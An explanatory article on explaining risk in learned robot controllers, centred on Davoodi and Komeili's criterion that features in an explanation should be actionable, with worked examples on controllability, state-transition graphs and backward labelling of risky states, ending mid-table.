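# Actionable features in explanations of risk in robots and control systems

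## Robot controllers, state features and risk

A robot whose controller learned by trial and error can fail in ways that its builders struggle to explain. An explanation of risk identifies the features of the robot's current state that are associated with danger, so that a person can see what kind of trouble the robot is in and perhaps what to change.

The controller of a simulated two-legged walking robot takes 24 numbers as input. When the robot is about to fall, an explanation might list the inputs most strongly associated with falling: the angle of the front hip, the speed at which that hip is turning, the tilt of the body, the downward speed, and several readings from the laser rangefinder (lidar) that measures distances to the terrain. The hip entries are useful because an engineer can picture the leg swinging less far or more slowly, and can look for what in the training made it swing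 that way. The tilt of the body nearly restates the problem, since a robot that is falling over is tilting, and no motor sets the tilt directly. The lidar readings may have some of the largest scores and still be of no use, because it is hard to say what a person would do to make the fourth reading, for example, a little smaller.

The case follows results from a simulated walker that Davoodi and Komeili (2021) reported in *Feature-Based Interpretable Reinforcement Learning based on State-Transition Models*. They concluded that a feature is useful in an explanation only if a person can picture a sequence of actions that would change it fairly predictably, and they called such features actionable. Judging this criterion requires a few terms from control and the study of explanation.

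### States, actions and policies

The robot in the example comes from Bipedal Walker, a standard test problem in which a simple machine with two jointed legs has to cross uneven ground. Gym's *BipedalWalker v2*, a documentation page from the software library that distributed the problem, lists the 24 numbers that make up the robot's state at one moment. Each number is a state feature. Four describe the body, or hull: its angle, its rate of turning, and its horizontal and vertical velocity. Each leg adds five more: the angle and speed of the hip, the angle and speed of the knee, and a flag that is 1 when the leg touches the ground. The remaining ten are lidar readings. The designers left out coordinates, so the state does not include the robot's position along the course. An explanation in terms of state features can use only the features the designers chose to include.

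An action is what the controller can do at a given moment, here setting four numbers between −1 and 1, one for the motor at each hip and knee. The motors therefore affect eight of the 24 features, the joint angles and speeds, fairly directly. They affect the other sixteen only through how the joints move the whole body and where it ends up.

$S$ is the set of possible states and $A$ is the set of possible actions. A transition is the step from one state to the next, and the transition function $T: S \times A \to S$ gives the next state for each state and action. García and Fernández (2015) use this notation in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*. If transitions are random, $T$ should return a probability for each possible next state, as it does in Saulières (2026), *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, but the simpler form is enough for most of what follows.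 For a real robot, the exact $T$ is usually unknown. Davoodi and Komeili build an estimate, $T^*$, from a log of past transitions.

A policy is the rule by which the controller chooses an action in each state, written $\pi(s) = a$. Reinforcement learning finds a good policy by trial and error. The controller acts and receives a number called the reward after each step, and training adjusts the policy to raise the total reward over time. According to Gymnasium's *Bipedal Walker*, the page for the current version of the problem, the robot earns points for moving forward, 300 or more for the whole course. It loses a few points for using its motors and 100 for a fall, and the run stops as soon as the hull touches the ground. Training typically produces a neural network, and an engineer cannot find out why the robot fell by looking through the network's weights.

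### Fatal, supercritical and risky states

A fatal state is one in which the run ends early in a catastrophic failure, such as a fall or a crash. An explanation given in a fatal state comes too late to prevent the failure. A supercritical state comes slightly earlier, when the robot is still upright and undamaged but will fall whatever the motors do.

Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues (2008), in *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, gave an early definition of the term, along with a test problem small enough to work through by hand. It is a simplified gas turbine with two state features, the fuel supply $f$ and the humming $h$, a vibration in the combustion chamber that can damage the machine. The controller can lower the fuel by 0.05, keep it, or raise it by 0.05. The humming then follows

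$$h_{t+1} = \max\left(2 f_{t+1} h_t,\ \frac{f_{t+1}}{5}\right),$$

so at any substantial level it grows whenever the fuel is above 0.5. The reward for arriving in a state is $4f^2 - \left(\frac{h - f/5}{5}\right)^2$, and a transition counts as fatal if its reward is below −1.

When the turbine is at fuel 0.9 and humming 1, failure is already unavoidable. The current reward does not show this, because it is about 3.2, far from the limit, and would satisfy an operator watching it. The controller can lower the fuel by only 0.05 per step. Even if it does so at every step, the humming rises through 1.7, 2.7, 4.1, 5.7 and 7.4 to 8.9, and the reward drops to about −1.7 on the sixth step. Every other sequence of actions keeps the fuel above 0.5 for longer and so also fails. Hans and colleagues designed the problem to contain many states like this.

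In the strict sense, a state is supercritical if no policy can keep the machine out of a fatal state. This can be checked by hand for the turbine, but not for a walker with continuous joint angles and motor commands, because nobody can go through all the policies. Davoodi and Komeili therefore replace "no policy" with "no *known* policy", and they call a state risky if it is fatal or supercritical in this weaker sense.

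The softening is probably unavoidable, but it has the drawback of making a supercritical label depend on how much the robot's controllers have explored as well as on the robot itself. In the method, all evidence about escaping from a state comes from the log of past runs, so the same posture may count as risky on one log and harmless on another in which some run happened to recover from it.

*SafeFall* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained a small network to recognise unavoidable falls in the Unitree G1, a full-scale humanoid robot, so that a second controller could take over and soften the landing. The network reads the roll and pitch of the pelvis, the angular velocity of the body, and the angle and speed of every joint. A recoverable stumble becomes a certain fall gradually, so here too the boundary is hard to locate. In their simulated falls, the team labelled the first two-thirds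 of the time before impact as safe and the last 100 milliseconds as falling, and left everything in between out of the training. The network works well as an alarm, with a false positive rate below 0.1%, but it outputs only fall or no fall, so an engineer who sees "fall" does not learn which joint was in the wrong place.

Where a probabilistic model of the task is available, risk can be a matter of degree. Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define the risk of a state $s$ as the chance of breaking a safety rule within the next $h$ steps under the safest available policy (this $h$ is a number of steps and has nothing to do with humming):

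$$\text{risk}(s, h) = \min_{\pi} P_{\pi}(\text{violation within } h \text{ steps of } s).$$

The user picks a threshold $\epsilon$, and an action is safe if the risk that follows it is no higher than $\epsilon$. In a safe state every action is safe, in a critical state only some are, and in a "dangerous" state none are, although nothing has gone wrong yet. If $\epsilon$ is zero and there is no limit on the number of steps, "dangerous" means the same as supercritical in the strict sense, which is that no policy can guarantee escape. This definition is cleaner than one that depends on known policies, but it needs a model with finitely many states and a probability for every transition, which a log of a robot's movements does not provide by itself.

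### How LIME and SHAP explain a single output

An explanation is local if it concerns one decision or state, and global if it describes the whole policy. Someone who asks "Why is the robot in danger now?" wants a local explanation. Local explanations are often easier to give, because a model that is complicated overall may behave simply near a single input.

A post-hoc method explains an already trained policy that was not designed to be readable. The alternative is a policy that people can read directly, such as a small decision tree. Davoodi and Komeili wanted a method that was both local and post-hoc. They argue that readable policies usually perform somewhat worse, and that a post-hoc method lets engineers train the controller however they like.

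LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, is a popular method of this kind, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*. It treats the model as a black box $f$ and needs only to feed inputs in and collect outputs. To explain the output for an input $x$, it proceeds as follows:

1. Perturb the input. Make many altered copies $z$ of $x$, for instance by deleting words from a text or shifting the numbers in a robot's state.
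2. Query the output. Run each copy through the model and record $f(z)$.
3. Fit a weighted linear model. Give each copy the weight $\exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is a distance and $\sigma$ sets the size of the neighbourhood, so that copies close to $x$ count for most. Then find the linear model $g$ that makes the weighted sum of squared errors $(f(z) - g(z))^2$ small while using only a handful of features.
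4. Read the weights of $g$. A large positive weight marks a feature that pushes the output up in the neighbourhood of $x$, and a negative weight marks one that pushes it down.

Ribeiro and colleagues introduce LIME with an example in which a model predicts that a patient has flu. LIME returns sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it, and a doctor can compare this with medical knowledge about flu. They also tried LIME on a text classifier that was meant to distinguish writing about atheism from writing about Christianity. The classifier was 94% accurate on held-out data, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which have nothing to do with either subject. In both cases the reader wants to know whether to trust a prediction, not how to change the features behind it.

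*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which starts from a model's average output, reveals the feature values one at a time, and credits each feature with the resulting change in the expected output. Because this change can depend on the order in which the features are revealed, SHAP averages it over all possible orders. The credits add up exactly to the difference between the average output and the output being explained.

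LIME and SHAP are feature attribution methods, which score how much each feature contributed to an output. To apply them to a controller, researchers usually treat the policy as the model, with the state as input and the action as output. Saulières counts thirteen works that do this with SHAP and three with LIME. The resulting scores help explain why the controller chose an action, but not why the state is dangerous. A robot can have good reasons for its next step and still be about to fall. To explain risk, the output being explained has to be a measure of risk.

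*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) is a recent example. Its failure score is linear, so it splits exactly into one term per number. Each term, $w_j(z_j - \bar{z}_j)$, is the number's difference from its average in successful runs, multiplied by its weight in the score. The method adds up the terms under named concepts, ranks the concepts, and has a language model turn the ranking into a short note. These numbers come from inside the policy, whereas the walker's came from its state, but the reader gets a similar list of names, ordered by contribution. Because only the size of the contribution determines the order, a name can top the list even if nobody can do anything about it.

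### What safe reinforcement learning leaves undone

Safe reinforcement learning aims to reduce a robot's risk rather than explain it. García and Fernández define it as learning policies that earn a high expected return where reasonable performance or respect for safety constraints also matters, during training or in use. Some methods change what training aims for. In a textbook example they repeat, two policies have almost the same expected return, 311 and 310 (plus an identical term for later reward), but the worst outcome is 44 under the first policy and 310 under the second. Maximizing expected return selects the first policy, while maximizing the worst outcome selects the second. Other methods keep the aim but change how the controller explores, using a teacher's advice or a measure of risk to steer it away from catastrophic actions. The safety chapter of *Deep Reinforcement Learning*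 (2026) covers hard constraints, cost budgets, and "shields" that intervene while the controller is running.

All of this can make a fall less likely, but it does not tell a person what makes up the risk of falling. Davoodi and Komeili propose their method to explain this.

A shield sits between the policy and the machine and blocks any action whose risk is above the threshold. Rieder and colleagues point out that a shield is typically a huge lookup table of permitted actions. Their shield for a simulated three-lane motorway, with cars that can change speed, has a size of 232,216. An operator who wonders why the car will not accelerate can learn from the table only that accelerating is forbidden.

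Their remedy is to fit decision trees to the shield. For the same motorway, the tree that sorts states by danger has 57 nodes. They measure explainability by the size of the trees and leave a user study to future work. This is normal in explainable reinforcement learning, where 55 of the 238 works that Saulières reviews report a user study.

Still, the trees might help because they can give reasons a driver can act on, such as a distance. In a worked example, an operator asks why a car may not hold its speed, and the explanation from the tree is that the obstacle is between 3 and 10 metres away. The state in that example contains only the positions of the car and the obstacle. Distance is the sort of quantity that a user of the method adds by hand, knowing what a driver would understand.

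## What makes a state feature actionable

Davoodi and Komeili require explanations of risk to use actionable state features. If an explanation links a rise in a feature with more danger, a human should be able to envision a sequence of actions that raises or lowers that feature "in a relatively predictable manner". For example, a driver who hears that the car ahead is too close can picture braking to widen the gap. Davoodi and Komeili came to this view while working on their method and state it in a single paragraph. They set no threshold for "relatively" and did not test whether people can picture such sequences. Where a system has no actionable features, they advise building some from its existing features, as they did with coordinates for a grid world.

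### The parts of the criterion

A state feature is actionable if a *human* can *envision* a *sequence of actions* that *changes* it *relatively predictably*. A feature can fail any one of these five conditions while meeting the other four.

The Acrobot is a two-link robot arm that hangs like a gymnast from a bar, with a motor at the elbow but none at the shoulder. *The Acrobot and Cart-Pole* (Tedrake, 2009) shows that this motor can balance the whole arm near the upright position. A computer with the equations of motion can work out the elbow torques and predict the shoulder angle at every moment. Hardly any person could, so the shoulder angle does not meet the "human" part of the definition of actionable.

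People can change a state feature, such as the lean of a bicycle, without being able to envision how they do it. To lean left, a rider first turns the handlebars slightly to the right. Many riders do this by habit and would get the first step wrong if asked to describe it.

Davoodi and Komeili do not say whose actions make a feature actionable, but their method includes only states that the machine can reach through its own actions. The friction of a factory floor should therefore not count as actionable for a walking robot. Drying a slippery floor is easy to imagine and has a predictable result, but the robot's motors cannot do it.

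A feature may also never change. *From Pixels to Factors* (Rodriguez-Sanchez, Allen and Konidaris, 2025) uses DoorKey, a small computer game in which the player has to open a door. The game picks the door's position at random at the start of each run, and the position then stays fixed. A person can perfectly predict the effect of any imagined sequence of moves on the door's position, because no move changes it.

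A robot hand shaking a die illustrates the last condition. The number on top will probably change, but nobody can predict the new number. A walker's lidar readings have a milder form of this problem, since a step's effect on them depends on the ground ahead.

### How the answer varies

Predictability comes in degrees, so any line between actionable and non-actionable features is a choice. A motor turns the walker's hip directly, so a person can guess the change in hip angle fairly well. Forward speed depends on several joints and on how the feet meet the ground, so guesses about it will be rougher.

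Whether a feature is actionable also depends on the person. A pilot knows that raising the nose reduces airspeed, while a passenger reading the same dial may think only of the throttle, or of nothing. It depends on the machine's actuators too. The Pendubot, which Tedrake mentions as a companion to the Acrobot, has a motor at the shoulder and none at the elbow. Both machines have the same joint angles as features, but in the Pendubot it is easy to picture moving the shoulder. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a similar point about learning systems in general, that the line between the learner's variables and those of its surroundings is specific to each learner.

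Whether a feature is actionable also depends on the current state. In FourRooms, another game that Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues use, the player can turn around, so whether "forward" changes the horizontal or the vertical position depends on which way the player faces. In the gas turbine of Hans and colleagues, cutting fuel once by 0.05 lowers the humming from 1 to 0.9 when fuel is at 0.5. But from the supercritical state at fuel 0.9, no sequence of actions lowers the humming before the turbine fails.

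Whether a feature is actionable can depend on how many actions the person may take. If the turbine starts at fuel 0.6 and humming 1, the humming rises to 1.1 after two fuel cuts but falls to 0.79 after four. Davoodi and Komeili's method looks only a fixed number of actions ahead, so a feature that takes longer than that to respond counts as not actionable in its explanations.

For an explanation of risk, it seems better to call a feature actionable only if a person can picture moving it in the direction that lowers the risk. Some features can move in only one direction, such as a drone's battery charge, which can only fall during flight. If risk grows as the charge falls, the pilot can only raise the risk by changing it. Battery charge would still count as actionable under the wording "increases or decreases", because a person can picture draining it.

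Saulières calls a feature actionable if the user knows which action or sequence of actions will raise or lower it. This is a stronger condition than Davoodi and Komeili's, which asks that the user can envision such a sequence, because a person can envision a sequence and be wrong about what it does. Davoodi and Komeili probably mean something close to knowing, since they speak of sequences that "can cause" the change, but their wording makes a confident mistake harder to rule out. Saulières also omits the word "relatively" and doesn't indicate how to treat a feature that a user can change only roughly. Saulières treats actionable features as a precondition for using the method, whereas Davoodi and Komeili's procedure will run on any features, and they rely partly on readers to pick out the useful ones from the result.

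### Understandable, visible and movable features

"Actionable" is easy to confuse with other good properties of a feature. The table gives rough judgements for a reader who knows some everyday mechanics.

| Feature | Understandable? | Visible? | Can the machine move it? | Can a person picture moving it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hip angle of a walking robot | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Colour of the traffic light ahead of a car | Yes | Yes | No | No |
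| Temperature inside a motor | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Shoulder angle of the Acrobot | Yes | Yes | Yes | Hardly |
| Weighted sum of 24 sensor readings | No | No | Yes | No |

An engineer who picks features because they are easy to read may end up with features the operator can't change, such as the color of a traffic light. The tilt of a walking robot's hull is easy to see and understand, but it is doubtful whether it counts as actionable. Motor temperature is actionable even for an operator who has never seen the inside of a motor, because they can picture cooling it by running it more gently.

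The last two rows concern the difference between what a machine can do and what a person can imagine it doing. Control theory and machine learning both have formal ways to measure what the machine can do, but none of them measures whether changing the feature would also reduce the risk. Work on responsive features studies that question.

### Controllability in control theory

Near a balance point, engineers often describe a machine by the linear equation

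$$\dot{x} = Ax + Bu.$$

Here $x$ lists the $n$ states, $\dot{x}$ lists their rates of change, and $u$ is the control input. The matrix $A$ describes how the states affect one another, and $B$ describes how the input directly affects them. The system is controllable if some control signal can take it from any starting state to any final state in finite time.

Suppose that a drone hovers in a gust. Let $x_1$ be its sideways speed, $x_2$ the speed of the wind, and $u$ the sideways push of the rotors. In suitable units, the wind drags the drone along and the gust slowly dies away:

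$$\dot{x}_1 = -x_1 + x_2 + u, \qquad \dot{x}_2 = -0.1\,x_2.$$

Neither the input nor $x_1$ appears in the second equation, so the wind speed is $x_2(0)\,e^{-0.1t}$ whatever the rotors do. The system is uncontrollable because the pilot can choose the drone's speed but not the wind's.

In larger systems this is harder to see, and engineers use a general test. They put the columns $B, AB, \dots, A^{n-1}B$ side by side in a matrix and check whether it has rank $n$, which means that the columns point in $n$ independent directions. The first column covers what the input pushes directly, and the later ones cover what those pushes lead to. For the drone,

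$$A = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 1 \\ 0 & -0.1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad \begin{pmatrix} B & AB \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The bottom row is zero, so the rank is 1 instead of 2. Tedrake also explains controllability through modes, the combinations of states that evolve independently of each other. If all the modes have different rates, the system is controllable exactly when the input reaches every mode. Here the input does not reach the mode that contains the wind.

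Suppose the second state is the drone's sideways position instead of the wind, and the air is still. The position changes at the rate $\dot{x}_2 = x_1$, so the matrix becomes $\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$, which has rank 2. This matches intuition, because the rotors change the position indirectly, by changing the speed.

The agreement does not hold in general. The Acrobot passes the controllability test near its upright position, but as Tedrake notes, such a machine may need an arbitrarily complex motion to reach a given state. A standard Acrobot controller often moves the state violently away from the balance point before bringing it back. Controllability guarantees that a suitable input signal exists but does not identify one. The definition also allows inputs of any size, whereas the walker's motor commands cannot exceed 1 and the turbine's fuel changes in steps of 0.05.

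A system can also fail the controllability test even when people can easily picture changing each of its features. Friedland notes in a textbook chapter on controllability that redundant state variables are a common cause of uncontrollability. If the drone's state included its speed twice, in metres per second and in kilometres per hour, no input could set the two numbers independently, and the system would be uncontrollable. Yet anyone who can picture speeding up the drone can picture raising either number. The results differ because controllability is a property of all the state variables together, while Davoodi and Komeili's criterion applies to one feature at a time.

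### Features that a program learns to control

A controller that receives only camera images has no list of named features to begin with. Bengio, Thomas and colleagues (2017), in *Independently Controllable Features*, proposed that a program could find good features by working out what it can control. They start from an autoencoder, a pair of neural networks in which the first, $f$, compresses an image $s$ into a few numbers, and the second, $g$, rebuilds the image from them. Each of these numbers is a learned feature $f_k$. The program trains a separate policy $\pi_k$ for each feature, with the aim that $\pi_k$ should change $f_k$ and leave the other features alone. Their measure of success is selectivity. Let $\Delta_k$ be the change in feature $k$ when action $a$ leads from the image $s$ to the next one. The selectivity of feature $k$ is then

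$$\text{sel}(s,a,k) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{|\Delta_k|}{\sum_j |\Delta_j|}\right],$$

which is the size of that change as a share of the total change in all the features, averaged over the images that may come next. If only feature $k$ moves, its selectivity is 1. If it moves together with one other feature by the same amount, its selectivity is 0.5. Training then minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_s\left[\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert s - g(f(s))\rVert^2\right] - \lambda \sum_k \mathbb{E}_s\left[\sum_a \pi_k(a|s)\,\log \text{sel}(s,a,k)\right].$$

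The first term is the image reconstruction error. The second term rewards feature-policy pairs with high selectivity, and $\lambda$ sets its weight.

In the first experiment, the program received images of a small square on a grid and could push it left, right, up or down. Two of its four features came to track the square's vertical position and two its horizontal position, although the program never received the coordinates. The four policies learned to push the square in the four directions. An autoencoder trained without selectivity also reconstructed the images properly, but it did not separate the two coordinates. A second experiment had eight actions, including a diagonal move, two that changed the square's colour, and two identical ways of moving down. Each feature came to respond to one action, and the policy for "down" could use either identical action.

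*Independently Controllable Factors* (2017), a longer follow-up, contains a harder version with two handwritten digits that the program could move separately. Selectivity was enough to recover all four coordinates without the rebuilding term. In the version with the square, training still worked when up to half of the actions failed or were replaced by random ones.

These are toy problems, but the result is relevant to Davoodi and Komeili's advice to construct actionable features where none exist. They built the coordinates for their grid world by hand, while a program found much the same coordinates from pixels in these problems.

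Selectivity still differs from actionability in two ways. First, it penalizes side effects. When a walker swings its hip, the hull shifts and the other leg takes more weight, so the hip angle would have fairly low selectivity even though a person can easily picture changing it. Second, basic selectivity ignores direction. If an action randomly raised or lowered a feature and changed nothing else, selectivity would be 1, the maximum. Bengio and colleagues also describe a directed form, which drops the absolute value in the numerator so that random rises and falls cancel out. They suggest it for cases where one policy raises a feature and another lowers it.

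### Recent work on controllable state variables

The method of Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues compares each action with doing nothing. They illustrate it with a desk lamp that has one switch for power and another for the colour of the light. The lamp may occasionally flicker by itself, so a change after someone presses a switch is weak evidence that the switch caused it. But if the light goes on far more often after a press than without one, the switch controls the power. The method takes the ratio of the next image's probability after an action to its probability after a "do nothing" action, and whatever the action does not affect cancels out.

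Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues tested the method on images from three small games, and it separated the controllable variables better than the alternatives they tried. In DoorKey, the hardest of the three, the learned features scored an average of 0.57 for the variable they were meant to capture, where 1 is a perfect match. Part of the shortfall probably comes from the door's position, which the player has to see but cannot change, and which the method is not designed to recover. The researchers also judge that earlier work by Thomas and colleagues, which used an approach similar to selectivity, had limited success in matching even a two-dimensional grid.

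Observing which features change along with the actions is not enough to find the controllable ones. Imagine a robot that works faster by day and carries a light sensor. The sensor's readings will correlate with the robot's actions, though no action changes the daylight. Liu, Cheng and Bogdan (2026), in *Discovering What You Can Control*, therefore choose actions at random, which breaks any such link. A feature $o^{(i)}$ lies within what they call the sphere of influence if forcing some action to a value $u$ changes the feature's distribution $h$ steps later:

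$$P\big(o^{(i)}_{t+h} \mid \text{do}(a_t = u)\big) \neq P\big(o^{(i)}_{t+h}\big).$$

The "do" marks an action that someone sets from outside, rather than one the policy chose. The procedure collects 80 runs of 200 steps under an ordinary exploring policy and 80 more under random actions. For each feature, it then compares how much the feature typically moves over 1, 5 and 10 steps. It includes the longer intervals because an action may take several steps to affect a feature.

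The feature-selection procedure was tested on simulated robots whose real features had been mixed with up to 100 irrelevant ones. In 11 of 12 settings, a policy trained on the selected features did as well as one trained on the true set. In the hardest version of a running task, a policy using the true set scored 472, one using the selected features scored 436, and one using every feature scored 63. Choosing features by their statistical association with the actions gave a score of only 33.

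This definition gives only a yes or no for each feature. Nearly all of the walker's 24 features would count as controllable, including the lidar readings, because walking differently changes them. A person also needs to know which actions affect a feature and whether they raise or lower it.

Other recent work studies features that matter even though no action can change them. *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features* (2026) classifies features by whether they are controllable and whether they are relevant to the reward, and concentrates on those that are relevant but uncontrollable. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026) distinguishes uncontrollable features that influence the controllable ones from those that are only noise. The wind acting on the drone is of the first kind, since the pilot cannot change it but has to allow for it. *Learning in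 Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics* (2026) builds the split between controllable and uncontrollable features into the definition of the learning problem, so that a program does not try to influence features it cannot change.

*CF-JEPA* (2026) takes a stricter approach, with a model that learns from video and then uses only the controllable part of the state for control. This works for moving backgrounds, but the paper acknowledges that it would fail where something uncontrollable interferes with the task, for example by blocking the view. That a feature is not actionable is therefore a poor reason to remove it from the controller's input, whether or not the explanation includes it.

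### Features that are predictable from the controls

The closest formal relative of the criterion may be a less well-known method. Richthofer and Wiskott (2017), in *PFAx*, search for features that a program can predict from their own past together with the control signal. PFAx is short for "predictable feature analysis, extended". It combines the raw inputs into a few features $m$ and chooses the combinations for which a simple linear forecast has the smallest error:

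$$m(t) \approx B\,m(t-1) + U\,u(t-1).$$

Here $u$ is the control signal, and the matrix $U$ holds its contribution to the forecast (this $B$ has no connection with the $B$ of control theory). The matrix has to be checked because a feature can be easy to predict without responding to the controls, like a light that blinks at a fixed rhythm. Once $U$ is known, the program can use the formula to compute the control signal that should bring the features closest to a target value.

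Richthofer and Wiskott tried this on a simulated rat that walked over a table at constant speed. The rat's input was the activity of 50 artificial place cells, each of which responds most strongly at one spot. After training on a random walk, the rat headed fairly directly for a chosen goal, most reliably when the program kept only two features.

The method became unreliable when there was an obstacle on the table. The features from the place cells did not represent the obstacle, so the planned path ran through it. A sensor measuring how much of the view each wall filled was helpful, but not dependably. In one case with the goal just behind the obstacle, the rat went around it when the program optimized its forecasts over 200 steps, but walked through it when the program used 220. The authors conclude that the method works for nearby goals but barely works for routes that need a detour.

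PFAx covers more of the criterion than selectivity or controllability, because it includes actions, change and predictability. But the linear model makes the predictions, and a person might have no idea what a weighted sum of 50 place cells stands for, even if the forecast is accurate.

### Testing the criterion on people

A program can compute all of these quantities without consulting anyone, but finding out whether a person can picture how to change a feature's value requires asking that person and checking the answer. The following test is an illustration, not a published protocol.

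1. Choose a state, a feature and a maximum number of actions. Show the person the state and the available actions.
2. Ask for a sequence that lowers the feature and another that raises it. "It can't be done" is an acceptable answer.
3. Ask what value the feature will have after each sequence, as a range that the person is 80% sure of.
4. Run each sequence in a simulator from the chosen state, many times if the outcome varies. For comparison, also run the same number of steps with no intervention.
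5. Check whether the feature moved in the right direction and ended up within the range.
6. Have a program search for any sequence that moves the feature the required way.

The feature's score for each direction is the share of correct answers across several people and states. A very wide range would nearly always be correct, so a range should count only if it is much narrower than the spread of values under random actions. If the program's search in the last step finds a sequence that people do not, the feature is like the Acrobot's shoulder angle. If the search also fails, there was probably no sequence for people to picture. Running Liu and colleagues' procedure first could save time by removing the features that no action affects.

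Suppose someone takes this test on the gas turbine, starting at fuel 0.7 and humming 1, with six actions allowed. They reason that less fuel means less humming, choose six fuel cuts, and predict humming between 0.7 and 0.9. In the simulator, humming rises to 1.72 and then falls to 1.24, still above its starting level. The same reasoning would have been right at fuel 0.5.

But if the controller had left the fuel at 0.7, the humming would have reached 7.5 after the same six steps. The person was right that cutting the fuel keeps the humming down, but wrong that the humming would fall below its starting level. Davoodi and Komeili's wording could refer to a comparison with either the starting level or the level reached without the cut. For a feature already heading towards danger, the comparison with doing nothing is probably more useful, since slowing the rise may be all that anyone can achieve,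 but a tester should record both.

Participants will also learn from the test. After two or three runs, most would notice that the humming falls only once the fuel is below 0.5, and their predictions would improve. First and later attempts therefore need separate scores, one for newcomers and one for people with some experience of the machine.

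## How the direction of risk is computed

Davoodi and Komeili's method takes a log of a machine's past transitions and the machine's current state, and returns one weight for each state feature. A positive weight means that risk rises as the feature increases near the current state, and a negative weight means that risk falls. Together the weights form the direction of risk, $g$. Davoodi and Komeili define $g$ for any quantity that depends on the state, so an engineer could also use the procedure to explain energy use, for example.

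A cart rolling towards a wall is simple enough to check each step by hand. Its state has two features, the gap $d$ to the wall and the speed $v$, both whole numbers. At each step the controller accelerates ($a = +1$), holds its speed ($a = 0$) or brakes ($a = -1$), and then

$$v' = \max(0, v + a), \qquad d' = d - v'.$$

A negative gap is a crash. The cart has no reverse gear.

### Building the state-transition graph

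The logged transitions can come from training either the controller under study or a different one, because the method doesn't use the policy. Once built, the graph can be used to explain any controller that runs the same machine.

Each node of the state-transition graph stands for a group of similar states. An edge from one node to another means the log contains at least one transition from a state in the first to a state in the second. The program goes through the log in order and adds each state to an existing node if it lies within a distance $\epsilon$ of the state that represents that node. Otherwise the state becomes the representative of a new node. With a small $\epsilon$, every state of the cart gets its own node. A walker never takes exactly the same posture twice, so without merging, its runs would never share a node. Merging can connect the start of one run to the end of another,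 so the graph can contain escapes that no single run made.

The edges don't record the controller's actions, so the graph can show that a way out exists but not what the controller did to take it. To look up a new state, the program picks the node with the nearest representative, however far away that is. A posture unlike anything in the log therefore gets the explanation for its closest logged neighbour, and the program gives no warning. Davoodi and Komeili admit that the graph is naive, but argue that a method that works with a crude graph should also work with a better one.

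### Spreading risk backwards

The program then labels the nodes:

1. It marks as risky every node that contains at least one fatal state.
2. It marks as risky every node whose outgoing edges all lead to risky nodes.
3. It repeats the second step until no new node qualifies.

For the cart, the first step marks every state with a negative gap. Writing the gap first, consider the state (0, 2). Even braking takes the cart to (−1, 1), so the program marks (0, 2) in the first round of step 2. From (2, 3) the cart can brake to (0, 2) or crash, so (2, 3) follows in the second round, and (5, 4), whose best option is (2, 3), in the third. A cart that brakes at every step still travels $(v-1) + (v-2) + \dots + 1 = v(v-1)/2$ before it stops. It is therefore risky exactly when

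$$d < \frac{v(v-1)}{2}.$$

This result depends on including edges from a node to itself. A cart standing at the wall, in state (0, 0), is safe only because it can stay there, which the graph represents with such an edge. Davoodi and Komeili describe edges only between different nodes. Without the edge to itself, the only exit from (0, 0) is to accelerate into the wall, so step 2 marks it as risky. The same then happens to (0, 1) and eventually to every other state, because a cart that has to keep moving always hits the wall. An implementation should keep these edges or count standing still as safe. Nodes where a run ended only because it reached its time limit need similar care, since they have no exits.

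The rule also treats every edge as a choice. This is true of the cart but not always of a walker. If a gust once pushed a falling walker upright, that one edge would be enough for the rule to class the node as safe. For hospital patients, who may recover or die from the same condition, Davoodi and Komeili use a separate formula with graded risk.

Some edges are missing because nobody tried the action. *StructRL* (Nowak, 2026) builds a similar graph from logged transitions to find routes to a goal, and describes missing edges as "unsupported, not impossible". Its graph policy makes no decision where the graph contains no route to the goal. The backward spread instead labels a state risky if the log contains no escape from it, in line with the "no known policy" of the softened definition.

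Recorded escapes are more trustworthy, at least under some conditions. Nowak proves that a machine can follow any recorded path to the goal if its environment is deterministic and states merged into one node lead to the same next nodes. The same reasoning applies to a recorded escape from danger, so under those conditions gaps in the log mostly cause false alarms. The second condition is hard to meet in practice, and Nowak's grouping of states in a continuous maze met it only partly.

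### The reachable set and the linear fit

To explain the current state, the program finds the state's node and runs a breadth-first search from it, collecting the nodes one edge away, then two, and so on to a depth of $n$. These nodes form the reachable set, $S^*$. Each node in the set supplies one data point, made up of the features of its representative state and its risk label. The program then fits a linear classifier that separates risky nodes from safe ones, or a linear regression if risk is a matter of degree. The fitted weights are $g$.

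The points here are states the machine can reach. They all have equal weight, and only the depth $n$ keeps the explanation local. LIME instead uses altered copies of the input, weighted by their closeness to it.

Suppose the cart is at (6, 3) and $n = 2$. Counting the start, it can reach 1 + 3 + 9 = 13 distinct states. The stopping distance in the table is $v(v-1)/2$, and the last column is a score, $v - 0.5d$.

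| Actions | Gap $d$ | Speed $v$ | Stopping distance | Label | $v - 0.5d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 3 | 3 | Safe | 0 |
| +1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | Risky | 3 |
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | Safe | 1.5 |
| −1 | 4 | 2 | 1 | Safe | 0 |
| +1, +1 | −3 | 5 | – | Risky (crash) | 6.5 |
| +1, 0 | −2 | 4 | – | Risky (crash) | 5 |
| +1, −1 | −1 | 3 | – | Risky (crash) | 3.5 |
| 0, +1 | −1 | 4 | – | Risky (crash) | 4.5 |
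| 0, 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | Risky | 3 |
| 0, −1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | Safe | 1.5 |
| −1, +1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | Risky | 2.5 |
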